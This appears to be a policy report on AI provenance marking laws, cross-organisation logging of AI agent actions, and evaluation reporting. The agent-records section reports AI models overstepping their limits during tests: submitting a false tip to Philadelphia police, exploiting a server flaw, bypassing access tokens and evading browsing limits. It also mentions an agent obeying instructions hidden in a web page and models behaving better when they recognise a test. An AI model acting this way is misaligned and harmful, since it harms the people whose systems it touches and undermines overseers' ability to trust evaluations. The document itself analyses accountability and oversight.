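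Signed metadata is also less reliable when software on a user's own computer creates it. Signing requires a private key, and if the software contains the key, a skilled user can extract it and sign anything. The code therefore relaxes its rules on protecting keys when a local installation can't handle them securely. A valid signature from such a program is much weaker evidence of an image's origin than one OpenAI makes on its own servers.

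The European Commission (2026) publishes a list of companies that have signed the code. As of 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section on marking and detection, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. The list did not include xAI, Midjourney or Stability AI, all of which have released image generators. A company can mark its output without signing the code, so the list doesn't show who adds marks. It also gives little indication of how much AI-generated content is covered.

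Genuine photographs rarely carry credentials either. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports on a crawler that collected 6,845 images, mainly from news sites, up to 1 July 2026. Only 15, or 0.22%, had a C2PA manifest. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, which suggests those six were AI images. One image had changed after signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a content delivery company re-encodes a file.

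The crawler records only what a website sends to its visitors. A photographer may have signed a picture, and the newspaper's publishing system may then have removed the manifest. The 0.22% figure therefore doesn't distinguish photographs that never had credentials from those that lost them, though in both cases the reader has nothing to check.

### Which companies the laws bind

The EU and California both require AI companies to mark their output, but they treat platforms very differently.

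In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. The article also requires organisations that use AI to disclose deepfakes and certain published texts. The marking requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). All the audits above took place before the December deadline, so they can't show whether the full requirement works.

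The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under European Commission guidance, companies that don't sign it must show by other means that their measures are adequate. Signatories agree to mark most images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark because it can't hold metadata. The marks must survive ordinary processing, such as compression, cropping and screenshots, as far as technically feasible.

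Signatories also have to provide a free detection tool, although smaller companies may charge heavy users. By 2 February 2027, they have to make it easier to find the right detector for an image. They can do this in several ways:

- A common interface could send a fact-checker's request to the detectors that might recognise the image.
- A public *signpost* in the image could tell software which company's detector to use.
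- A group of companies could run a shared detector that others can join.

Any of these would address the problem of having to try every company's tool, at least among the signatories. A platform could also use a signpost to learn that an image has a watermark, even one it can't read.

The code does much less to prevent the stripping of marks and metadata. When someone gives an AI tool an image that already has metadata, signatories must keep that metadata where technically feasible. They must also forbid users to remove marks deliberately, though for open-source systems a note in the documentation is enough. But signatories that run platforms are only "encouraged" to preserve the metadata on AI content. Article 50 binds AI providers and the organisations that use their systems, so a platform that only hosts other people's images can strip a manifest without breaching it.

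Open-source AI systems remain subject to Article 50. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission's final guidelines distinguish these systems from components, such as a model on its own. A developer who publishes only a model may therefore have fewer duties than the company that turns it into an image app. If a private user runs the model at home, there may be no company to enforce the rule against.

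California already requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces an amendment that the governor signed on 30 September. From 1 January 2027, the amended law will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect provenance data, show whether it identifies content as AI-generated or as coming from a camera, and let users inspect it. These platforms may not "knowingly strip" digital signatures or data about the system that made the content, "to the extent technically feasible."

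| Company | EU, Article 50 and the code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of an AI tool | Has to mark output, including text | Has to mark images, video and audio if it has over a million monthly users |
| Site that offers AI systems for download | No duty as a host | From 2027, may not knowingly offer systems that don't add the required disclosures |
| Large platform | Encouraged to preserve metadata, if it signs the code | From 2027, has to detect and display provenance data and may not knowingly strip it |
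| Camera maker | No duty | Has to mark recordings by default on devices first produced for sale from 2028 |
| Company that resizes images for websites | No duty | No duty, unless it also counts as a large platform |

The words "knowingly" and "technically feasible" leave room for excuses. A platform could claim that its compression software drops manifests automatically. But platforms have been told about this in several audits, so it would be hard for them to claim ignorance, and Cloudflare has shown that a company can resize images and keep their credentials. The excuse would be stronger for an unusual file type than for an ordinary photograph.

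The amendment also changed the rule on downloads. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), the earlier law let platforms comply by allowing users to download content with its provenance data attached, which made copyright owners worry about piracy. Platforms can now let users download the data without the content. The ban on stripping provenance data also extends to content users download from a platform, which addresses the loss Rijsbosch and colleagues found when they downloaded their own posts.

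California's platform rule may not cover watermarks. Platforms only have to act on data that complies with or is interoperable with a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. When Bontcheva and colleagues wrote the EU code, they found that such standards existed for signed metadata but not yet for other kinds of marks. Platforms may therefore have to read signed metadata, which is the easiest kind of mark to lose, but not more durable marks.

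The rule for download sites comes from the 2025 law, which AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) reproduces. It is one of the few rules that could reach open-weight models, because it applies to sites that offer source code or weights. But it refers to the disclosures that the law requires of providers with over a million monthly users, so it is unclear whether a site may offer a smaller developer's unmarked system. The rule also can't stop someone from downloading a compliant system and switching off the marks.

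Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation for providers, platforms and camera makers. The clause on daily violations doesn't mention download sites. If a court counted only days, a platform that broke the rule for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is very little for the largest platforms. Counting each stripped image separately would make the penalty enormous.

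Indicator's March audit listed other places where labelling rules had passed or would soon take effect, including India, South Korea and Vietnam.

### Privacy

WITNESS, a human rights group, supports AI transparency rules but warns that provenance tools could expose people who have never used AI. Its *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examines seven scenarios. In one, quoted in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that her distributors require and enters her name and email address. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation. The clip carries her name because she has never opened the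 menu where she could turn this setting off.

Better coverage makes her position worse because more platforms keep the manifest that names her. If she posted the clip on a platform that strips manifests, the audits would count that as a failure, but the public copy would not include her name.

WITNESS also worries that governments could require people to attach their identity to content before publishing it, which the C2PA specification doesn't prohibit. People who check content face a risk too. If a journalist looks up a leaked image in an online store of provenance data, the store's operator may learn who is investigating it.

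One reply is that nobody needs the filmmaker's name to know whether a machine made her video. Jacobo Castellanos, who works on AI governance at WITNESS, argues that provenance technology can authenticate content and protect the people who create it if it has the right safeguards. C2PA intends for people to choose whether to include personal details, and allows some sensitive ones to be removed. The World Privacy Forum answers that product makers can override this guidance, that some kinds of statement can't be removed, and that removed information may still be accessible in some cases. The filmmaker's software gave her a choice, but she didn't know about it.

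The new rules partly protect privacy. The EU code directs signatories to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the richer metadata it encourages, unless the information is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. Signatories' detection services also have to delete uploaded content immediately after checking it. In California, platforms can meet their duties to detect and show provenance data without keeping or displaying personal information.

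But California's exception doesn't extend to the ban on stripping. That ban protects digital signatures, which the 2025 law defines as identifying "the user or entity" that vouches for the information. Read literally, the ban could stop a platform from deliberately removing a signature that contains a journalist's name. A company's signature on behalf of all its users would avoid the problem, because it identifies the software and not the person.

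### Unreliable results and misplaced trust

A second objection is that the technology cannot deliver what marking laws promise. Microsoft's researchers considered many combinations of manifests, watermarks and fingerprints that a verifier might find. The Decoder reports that 40 of these combinations gave lower confidence or no reliable conclusion.

Marks can also mislead when they work as designed. The California committee describes how someone could make a real photograph look fake by putting it through an AI tool that adds a watermark and changes nothing else. A politician could do this to discredit genuine evidence of misconduct.

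Microsoft proposes showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving the rest to specialists. This would reduce errors but leave many checks without a useful answer. The EU code also allows for the technology's limits, since it requires reliability only as far as technically feasible and treats detection without marks as too immature to rely on. Neither measure fully solves the problem of the real photograph with an AI watermark. A detector can correctly report that the photograph passed through an AI tool, but viewers may take that to mean the scene never happened.

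Imperfect marks can still help. In July 2026 a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread widely online. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that detection tools identified it from an invisible watermark. By then many people had already seen the picture, but the finding helped journalists correct the record. If the platforms had read the watermark at upload, they could have labelled the image from the start.

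An accurate label can also be unfair. Techdirt points out that people who write in a second language and some disabled people use AI for legitimate help. A label that shows only that someone used AI puts their work in the same category as deliberate deception. The EU code encourages companies to record which operations an AI tool performed. Platforms could then choose to show whether the tool made a small correction or invented a scene.

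Partial labelling may also make people trust unlabelled content too much. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist, told Indicator that incomplete labelling could have unexpected effects on trust. The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, described in the first section, gives this concern some support.

When OpenAI's checking tool finds no mark on an image, it doesn't report that the image came from somewhere else. This helps a journalist who uploads a suspicious image and reads the result, but not someone scrolling through a feed who sees AI labels on some posts and not others, with no explanation of what a missing label means.

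California's approach is to mark genuine recordings as well, so that fewer of them lack a mark. Platforms might then favour content with a verified origin, as Paquin (2026) expects in *Privacy for C2PA signers*. But people who remove their details for safety could come under suspicion, along with those whose cameras add no marks. California's camera rule applies only to devices first produced for sale from 2028, so many genuine photographs will lack marks for years after that.

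## Records of what AI agents do across organisations

When an AI agent books a hotel room or cancels an order, it usually leaves no file that could be watermarked. It changes an entry in a company's database, and the evidence of how that happened is spread across several companies' logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats agent identifiers as a broader version of watermarks. An identifier can cover everything an agent does, including its use of other companies' tools. But like a manifest or a call signature, it helps only if other companies keep it and pass it on.

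### What a log has to record

After something goes wrong, investigators usually want to know who authorised the action, which agent and model took it, and what it changed.

To show who authorised an action, a log must include the user's instruction, any limits the user set, and each later step where one party let another act on its behalf. The user's name alone isn't enough, because an agent can exceed its instructions.

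To show which agent acted, the log needs the operator's name, the model version and an identifier for each running copy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifying individual copies because a system may run many identical ones. If a company runs 500 copies of an agent and one of them reads a malicious web page, the model's name won't identify that copy.

The log can show what changed only if it includes both the request the agent sent and the response it got. An agent's report that it cancelled an order is weaker evidence than the shop's record of the cancellation.

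*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also calls for records of the messages between agents, their intermediate outputs and the relevant context. Investigators need these because a model can respond differently to the same input, so rerunning it may not reproduce the mistake.

No single company has all this information. The company that runs a user's assistant knows what the user asked for, and the shop knows what it sold.

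### A booking that crosses four companies

Alice asks her AI assistant to book a hotel room in Lisbon for at most €200. The assistant passes the task to a travel firm's agent. That agent calls a *tool server*, a service that lets agents use other software, in this case a booking system. The tool server then has a payment company charge Alice's card. Alice ends up with a €900 suite that she can't cancel.

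Each company keeps a log. The assistant created an identifier for the task, and each company copied it into its log entries and sent it on.

| Time | Company | What its log records | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Assistant's company | Asks the travel firm for a room at up to €200 | 7f3a |
| 14:02:08 | Travel firm | Receives the request, with the limit | 7f3a |
| 14:02:31 | Travel firm | Orders a €900 suite | 7f3a |
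| 14:02:32 | Tool server | Receives the order, with no limit | 7f3a |
| 14:02:34 | Payment company | Charges Alice's card €900 | 7f3a |

An investigator who searches the logs for 7f3a can quickly see that the limit reached the travel firm and went no further. The travel firm's detailed records may explain why, for example by showing that its agent followed instructions hidden in a hotel's web page.

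Suppose the travel firm's software replaces the identifier 7f3a with a new one, c910, on the order. The tool server and the payment company then copy c910. A search for 7f3a finds the first two entries but nothing about the suite, although the other three companies did everything right.

If the travel firm recorded that 7f3a became c910, it can still connect the two halves. But everyone else has to rely on the records and cooperation of the company that probably made the mistake. Alice can also connect the charge to her request from her card statement. But the statement doesn't show which company lost the limit, and many actions, such as deleting a file, don't produce one.

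Without a shared identifier, investigators can try to match entries by time. The tool server's records show that the order came from the travel firm. If the firm's agent usually takes 10 to 40 seconds to turn a request into an order, the right order should fall within that 30-second window. At two orders a minute, the window will contain about one other order, and the hotel's city will probably show which is the right one. At 100 orders a second, it will contain about 3,000 others. If one in 1,000 of those is for the same city and dates, about three fit as well as Alice's does. If the two companies' clocks may also disagree by up to five seconds in either direction, the window grows to 40 seconds and the number of other matching orders rises to about four.

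Matching by time gets harder if the travel firm combines several customers' bookings into one order, or if its agent retries after an error. Even a certain match shows only that the order followed Alice's request, which isn't evidence that she permitted it.

Losses also compound with each handover, as in the first section. If each of the booking's three handovers independently preserves the identifier 90% of the time, investigators can follow 73% of bookings to the end. For a task with 20 handovers, the figure is about 12%.

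### Identifiers, signatures and credentials

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need shared external systems, much as the web needed a common way to secure connections. These systems would, among other things, attribute actions to particular agents and the people behind them. Several building blocks for attribution already exist, though engineers developed some of them for other purposes.

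*Trace Context*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), works like the identifier in Alice's booking. Each request carries a random 32-character identifier for the whole task and a 16-character one for the current step. A service copies the task identifier into its own outgoing requests and replaces the step identifier with a new one. The logs then show which entries belong to the same task and which step led to which.

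The standard's designers wanted to help engineers find slow or broken parts of a system, so some of its features are poorly suited to accountability. It lets a service at the edge of a company's network discard the incoming identifier and start a new one, which protects the company's tracing system from outsiders who might flood it with requests. The travel firm could therefore follow the standard and still break the trace. Many companies also record only a sample of traces. A 1% sample is enough to find a slow server, but it would probably not include Alice's booking. The identifier is also unsigned, so anyone can copy it or make one up.

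*HTTP Message Signatures*, an IETF standard, lets the sender of a web request sign chosen parts of it. *Web Bot Auth*, a set of specifications from an IETF working group, applies this to automated visitors:

1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request and includes that address.
3. The website fetches the key and checks the signature.

Companies that relay the request must leave the signed parts unchanged. Cloudflare or a similar company can check signatures on a site's behalf. The signature covers the text of a submitted form only if the sender also signs a hash of that text. Without the hash, a site can prove who sent the form but not what text it contained.

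A signed request identifies only the company that sent it. The tool server can see from the signature that the travel firm is ordering the suite, but not that the order began with Alice. Investigators could still trace the order back one company at a time, as the telephone industry does with suspicious calls, as long as every company keeps its logs and answers questions.

*Delegation credentials* are meant to show who an agent is acting for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South and colleagues, 2025) explains that agents often impersonate their users instead. For example, if an assistant logs in to a website as its user, Alice, the website's records show only Alice. The alternative is a token, a small signed file that names both Alice and the agent she authorised.

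*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) describes how to issue a delegation token with existing login technology. Alice signs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms people's identities to other websites. She registers her assistant there and issues it the token. A website can then check Alice's identity and the assistant's permission with the provider.

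This works when the assistant deals with a website directly, but is harder when the assistant passes the task to another agent. Many websites use a protocol called OAuth 2.0 to let one program act in another on a person's behalf. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth is designed for cases where the person is there to consent and permission passes only once. Companies that use OAuth unchanged for agents either let the agent reuse the person's token or give the agent a permanent key with broad powers. Both make it harder to tell who did what. According to *AI Identity*, a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and an industry guideline both identify the lack of a standard format for chains of delegation as an obstacle to business adoption.

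*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes such a format. The receiver has to check every step in the chain, and no agent can pass on more permission than it has. If Alice's token recorded her €200 limit, the travel firm couldn't pass on permission to spend €900, and the payment company would refuse the charge. A credential can therefore prevent a loss that a trace identifier would only help to explain. But the payment company has to require the whole chain, because the charge will still go through if it also accepts the travel firm's ordinary key.

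| Building block | Agent's operator | Companies in the middle | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | Creates one for each task | Copy it into every outgoing request | Records it |
| Signed request | Publishes a key and signs | Leave the signed parts unchanged | Checks the signature and records the result |
| Delegation credential | Obtains the user's permission in a token | Pass on the same permission or less | Checks every step |
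| Agent identifier | Gives each running copy its own | Pass it on with the task | Records it |

### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents, with data up to 31 December 2025.

| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Publishes a stable name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
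| Presents itself to websites much as an ordinary Chrome user would | 6 |
| Signs its web requests | 1 |
| Has no documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Shows detailed traces of its actions | 10 |
| Shows summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool use | 6 |
| Has no usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the one product in the index that signs its requests. The index doesn't cover websites, so it doesn't show how many of them check those signatures. It also counts products, not actions, so if ChatGPT Agent accounts for a large share of what agents do on the web, the share of signed requests could be much higher than one in 30.

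The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments. Some companies may keep good internal logs that they don't describe publicly. On the other hand, a detailed trace on a user's screen doesn't help an investigator at another company unless it includes an identifier that both companies recorded.

Companies that sell agents to businesses generally leave disclosure to their customers. HubSpot, for example, lets companies build agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues note that neither HubSpot nor the customer can fully see what the other contributed to the agent. An agent's records can therefore have gaps before it contacts anyone else.

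Shared software could improve coverage quickly. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, and six support Agent-to-Agent, a protocol for agents that work together. If the standard software for these protocols passed on trace identifiers by default, developers could take part by installing an update. Most websites joined Certificate Transparency with as little effort, because certificate authorities logged their certificates for them.

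### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that infrastructure for agents is less mature in detecting and remedying harmful behaviour. Anthropic had trouble with detection in 2026 despite having extensive records of its own models' actions.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had instructed the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model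 left the name and contact fields blank.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that the site had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips.

Anthropic and the police each had part of the story:

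| | Anthropic's records | The police website's records |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the tip | Yes | Yes |
| That an AI model wrote it | Yes | No |
| Which model, and for what task | Yes | No |
| What happened to the tip afterwards | No | Yes |

The police didn't know about the incident until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic gave them the tip's text and date, which made it easy to find in the site's records. Both Anthropic's record and the police record had survived, but nothing in the police record pointed to Anthropic. Tracing the tip to its author would have been much harder, and the police had no reason to try because they had never vetted the tip.

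A signed request could have identified the visitor to the website as an Anthropic agent, if Anthropic's testing system had signed it and the site, or a company that filters its traffic, had checked the signature. But a signature wouldn't have helped Anthropic find the tip sooner, because Anthropic already had the record. Anthropic noticed the tip after 72 days, and the call to the police came nine days later. A rule requiring prompt reports could have shortened only those nine days. As with the unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's address, the company best placed to recognise the evidence had access to it but didn't look in time.

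Records are hard to search because there are so many of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the AI agent it had used to choose which transcripts to scan had missed some. Anthropic discovered this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and then found a fourth incident, from January.

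Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found no other incidents at least as severe. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, less than three weeks before it found the false tip. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it far less severe than a break-in. But what such a search finds depends on which transcripts a company includes and what it looks for.

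Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the October findings. Besides submitting forms, its models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed fees or access tokens to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

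Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders can't compare Anthropic's account with the records of the sites involved. The Philadelphia case is an exception because the police spoke publicly. The police agreed that their safeguards had limited the impact, but said this didn't make the incident any less serious.

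Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects other people's websites even if the owners keep no useful records, but it makes the tests less realistic.

### Who has to keep logs under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

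These duties were meant to start on 2 August 2026. A law called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as lifts.

| Party | Duty to keep logs under Articles 19 and 26 |
|---|---|
| Company that sells a recruitment agent | Yes, for logs it controls |
| Employer that uses the agent | Yes, for logs it controls |
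| Company that runs Alice's assistant | None, because booking hotels isn't a high-risk use |
| Alice | None, because the duty excludes personal use |
| Tool server that runs ordinary software | None, because it isn't an AI system |
| Website that an agent visits | None |

The false tip in Philadelphia would have been outside these rules even in Europe, because filling in random web forms isn't a high-risk use.

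The articles also don't require anyone to pass on an identifier, so a recruitment agent's provider and the employer could both keep perfect logs that nobody can connect to those of a background-checking service. The provider may be able to fix this by contract. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with most of its tool suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. That agreement could require the service to keep logs and preserve identifiers.

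Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic found the January break-in only after it discovered the missing transcripts in August. By then, a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had those from January.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The log needed to explain Alice's booking also records where she is going, when, and how much she can spend. The trace identifier is random and reveals nothing by itself, but any companies that hold it can use it to combine their records about her. When the travel firm drops the identifier, Alice gets some privacy but can no longer get an explanation of her booking.

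Using a new identifier for each task stops companies from using it to follow Alice from one task to the next. Each company can also keep its own log and disclose entries only for a particular investigation. Delegation tokens can also disclose little, since the payment company needs to know that Alice approved €200 but not why she is going to Lisbon. Some risk remains because logs can leak and governments can demand them.

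A simpler approach would rely on a few large companies. Almost all the agents in the index use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these three could record much of what agents do without anyone else's help. But they would then hold a great deal of information about other companies and their customers. *Visibility into AI Agents* discusses similar concerns about privacy and the concentration of power. Their records would also be incomplete, because a model's developer sees the text that goes into and out of the model, but not what a tool server did with the order.

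The travel firm's log could also reveal company secrets to competitors, such as how its agent compares hotels and what instructions it follows. Instead of publishing the log, the firm could give an outside party a hash of each day's entries and later show the entries themselves to an investigator in confidence. The hash would prove that the firm hadn't changed the entries since handing it over, but not that they were accurate or complete in the first place.

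*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests deciding in advance who is accountable, instead of relying on investigators to work it out afterwards. The assistant's company could promise to refund Alice no matter what went wrong, then try to recover the money from the travel firm. Alice would get her money back even if the logs didn't show who made the mistake. The assistant's company would bear the loss in that case, so it would have a reason to work only with firms that preserve identifiers. But a refund doesn't prevent the next mistake, and it can't undo harms such as a leaked medical record.

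### Agents on the open web

Some developers object to requiring agents to identify themselves. Perplexity, an AI search company, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant". According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent.

A website can have good reasons to want to know which visitors are AI agents. Agents can overload it or commit fraud, and its owner may need someone to contact when an agent misbehaves. But an online shop could also block outside agents so that customers have to use its own assistant. A developer whose agent identifies itself could then lose access, while a competitor whose agent looks like an ordinary Chrome user gets in. As long as websites treat identified agents worse than unidentified ones, developers have a reason not to identify theirs.

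Websites could reward agents for signing, for example with fewer tests to prove they are human or a higher limit on requests. Small developers could benefit too, because anyone can create and publish a key, whereas a telephone carrier needs an approved organisation to issue its certificate. But each website has to decide which signers to trust. If most sites leave this to a few companies with lists of approved agents, a small developer could have the same problem as a small mailing list under ARC.

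Refusing all unsigned visitors would be much more drastic, because people don't sign their requests. On a site like PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, it would shut out real witnesses, some of whom leave the name field blank because they are afraid.

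## Reporting the results of AI evaluations

Evaluations are tests that estimate what a model could do, or would tend to do, ideally before it causes harm, whereas logs record what an AI system has already done. A developer might test whether its model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, or ask outside testers to find out. The result can help a regulator decide whether to step in, a company decide whether to build a product on the model, and a *host*, which runs models on its servers for other people, decide whether to offer it. Most users never read the result but depend on the people who do.

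An evaluation report usually identifies the model only by name, whereas a C2PA manifest contains a hash of the content it describes. If somebody changes the model but keeps the name, the report still appears to apply.

### What a result depends on

Suppose a developer gives a new model 200 questions about laboratory work that would help someone make a biological weapon. Human specialists get half of them right. The developer runs the test in four ways, with these invented results:

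| How the developer ran the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on, one attempt per question | 6% |
| Safeguards off, one attempt | 41% |
| Safeguards off, with a tool for searching scientific papers, one attempt | 52% |
| The same, counting the best of ten attempts | 68% |

The developer could truthfully report that the model scored 6%, or that it beat the specialists. The 6% figure is relevant to an ordinary customer who can't get around the safeguards. The higher figures matter more if a thief might copy the weights, or if the developer plans to publish them. To tell which figure applies, a reader needs to know several things:

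- The exact version of the model matters because developers often keep training a model after they test it.
- Safeguards include the model's trained refusals and any separate filters on its input and output.
- Tools such as web search or a program for running code can raise a score a lot.
- Testers differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities, which researchers call *elicitation*. They can write better prompts, allow more attempts or give the model extra training. A low score after little effort is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.
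- Every test has known limits. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so a score of 52% isn't clearly better than the specialists' 50%.

Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, describes how Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The new rating was still no higher than "low", but anyone who had relied on the earlier one had assumed a safeguard that was partly missing.

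Another limit is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this may be more common than the company believes. The problem most affects tests of a model's tendencies, because good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Results also go out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers a four-week window. An assessment can instead define which later models it covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also hold for future models within a specified scope. This saves work, but somebody has to check whether each new model falls within that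 scope.

The report itself can also change. Anthropic gave METR two versions of its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed each separately. A customer who read one version with the review of the other could easily be confused about which criticisms still applied.

### When someone changes the model

Suppose the developer in the example sells its model only through its own servers and tells the regulator that the risk is low because the safeguards keep the score at 6%. A company that makes laboratory software then *fine-tunes* the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples). The company only wants better answers to its customers' questions, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless.

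The 6% figure no longer describes the model that the laboratories use. The 41% figure is still a rough guide to what the model can do without safeguards, unless the new examples taught it relevant laboratory skills. The developer knows about the change because the fine-tuning took place on its servers. Its separate filters may still be running. The company knows what the new version is for. The regulator has an accurate report about a different version, and the scientists who use the software see only the product's name.

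Models with open weights are harder to track. Suppose the developer also publishes the weights of a smaller model, along with an evaluation report. A host downloads the weights and compresses them so that the model runs more cheaply. It removes the model's refusals because some customers dislike them, adds a search tool, and offers the result under the model's original name. The download did not include the developer's filters, and the developer has no routine way to learn what the host changed.

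| Change | Who knows | Which results still help |
|---|---|---|
| A customer fine-tunes the hosted model | Customer and developer | Results with safeguards off, as a rough guide |
| A host compresses open weights | Host | Most results, roughly, until someone repeats the tests |
| A host removes the refusals | Host | Only results with safeguards off |
| A host adds a search tool | Host | Only results from tests with a similar tool |

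The law rarely requires those who know that a model has been modified to tell anyone. Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires frontier developers to publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" version. But a customer doesn't become a frontier developer under that law through a little fine-tuning, and it isn't clear whether the original developer has to report on a version that a customer made on the developer's servers.

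Contracts could fill part of this gap. The developer could require customers to report what they change and to repeat certain tests. It can enforce this on its own servers by cutting off a customer who refuses. It could put the same condition in the licence for its open weights, but would struggle to find out which hosts were ignoring the condition.

Developers could also put a hash of the tested weights in the report. A host could then prove to an auditor that it serves the same weights. Harmless compression would change the hash, and so would removing the model's refusals, so a mismatch would show only that the model needs another look. A match wouldn't show which filters and tools the host uses. Ordinary users couldn't check the hash, because they never receive the weights.

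A host would learn more by repeating the tests, but may be unable to. Developers often keep questions that test for dangerous capabilities secret, partly because the questions are hazardous and partly because a model could learn the answers in training. The host would need the developer or a trusted tester to run the tests.

The size of this coverage gap depends on how people reach the model. Suppose 60% of use goes through the developer's own unmodified service, 25% through fine-tuned versions and 15% through outside hosts, and two-thirds of the use through outside hosts involves an altered model. The original report then describes 65% of use. As with unmarked images, the remaining 35% probably includes more than its share of dangerous use, because someone who wants help with a weapon will look for a version without refusals.

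### How much developers report

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Changes to the index partly explain the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several of its 100 indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. With these changes, the average would probably have fallen even if every company had disclosed as much as before. The scores also cover much more than evaluations, such as training data and a model's effects after release.

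According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports, and the index team had to prepare reports for the other six, among them Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. That edition's models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, are now well over a year old, so the index is better evidence of companies' reporting habits than of what anyone knows about current models.

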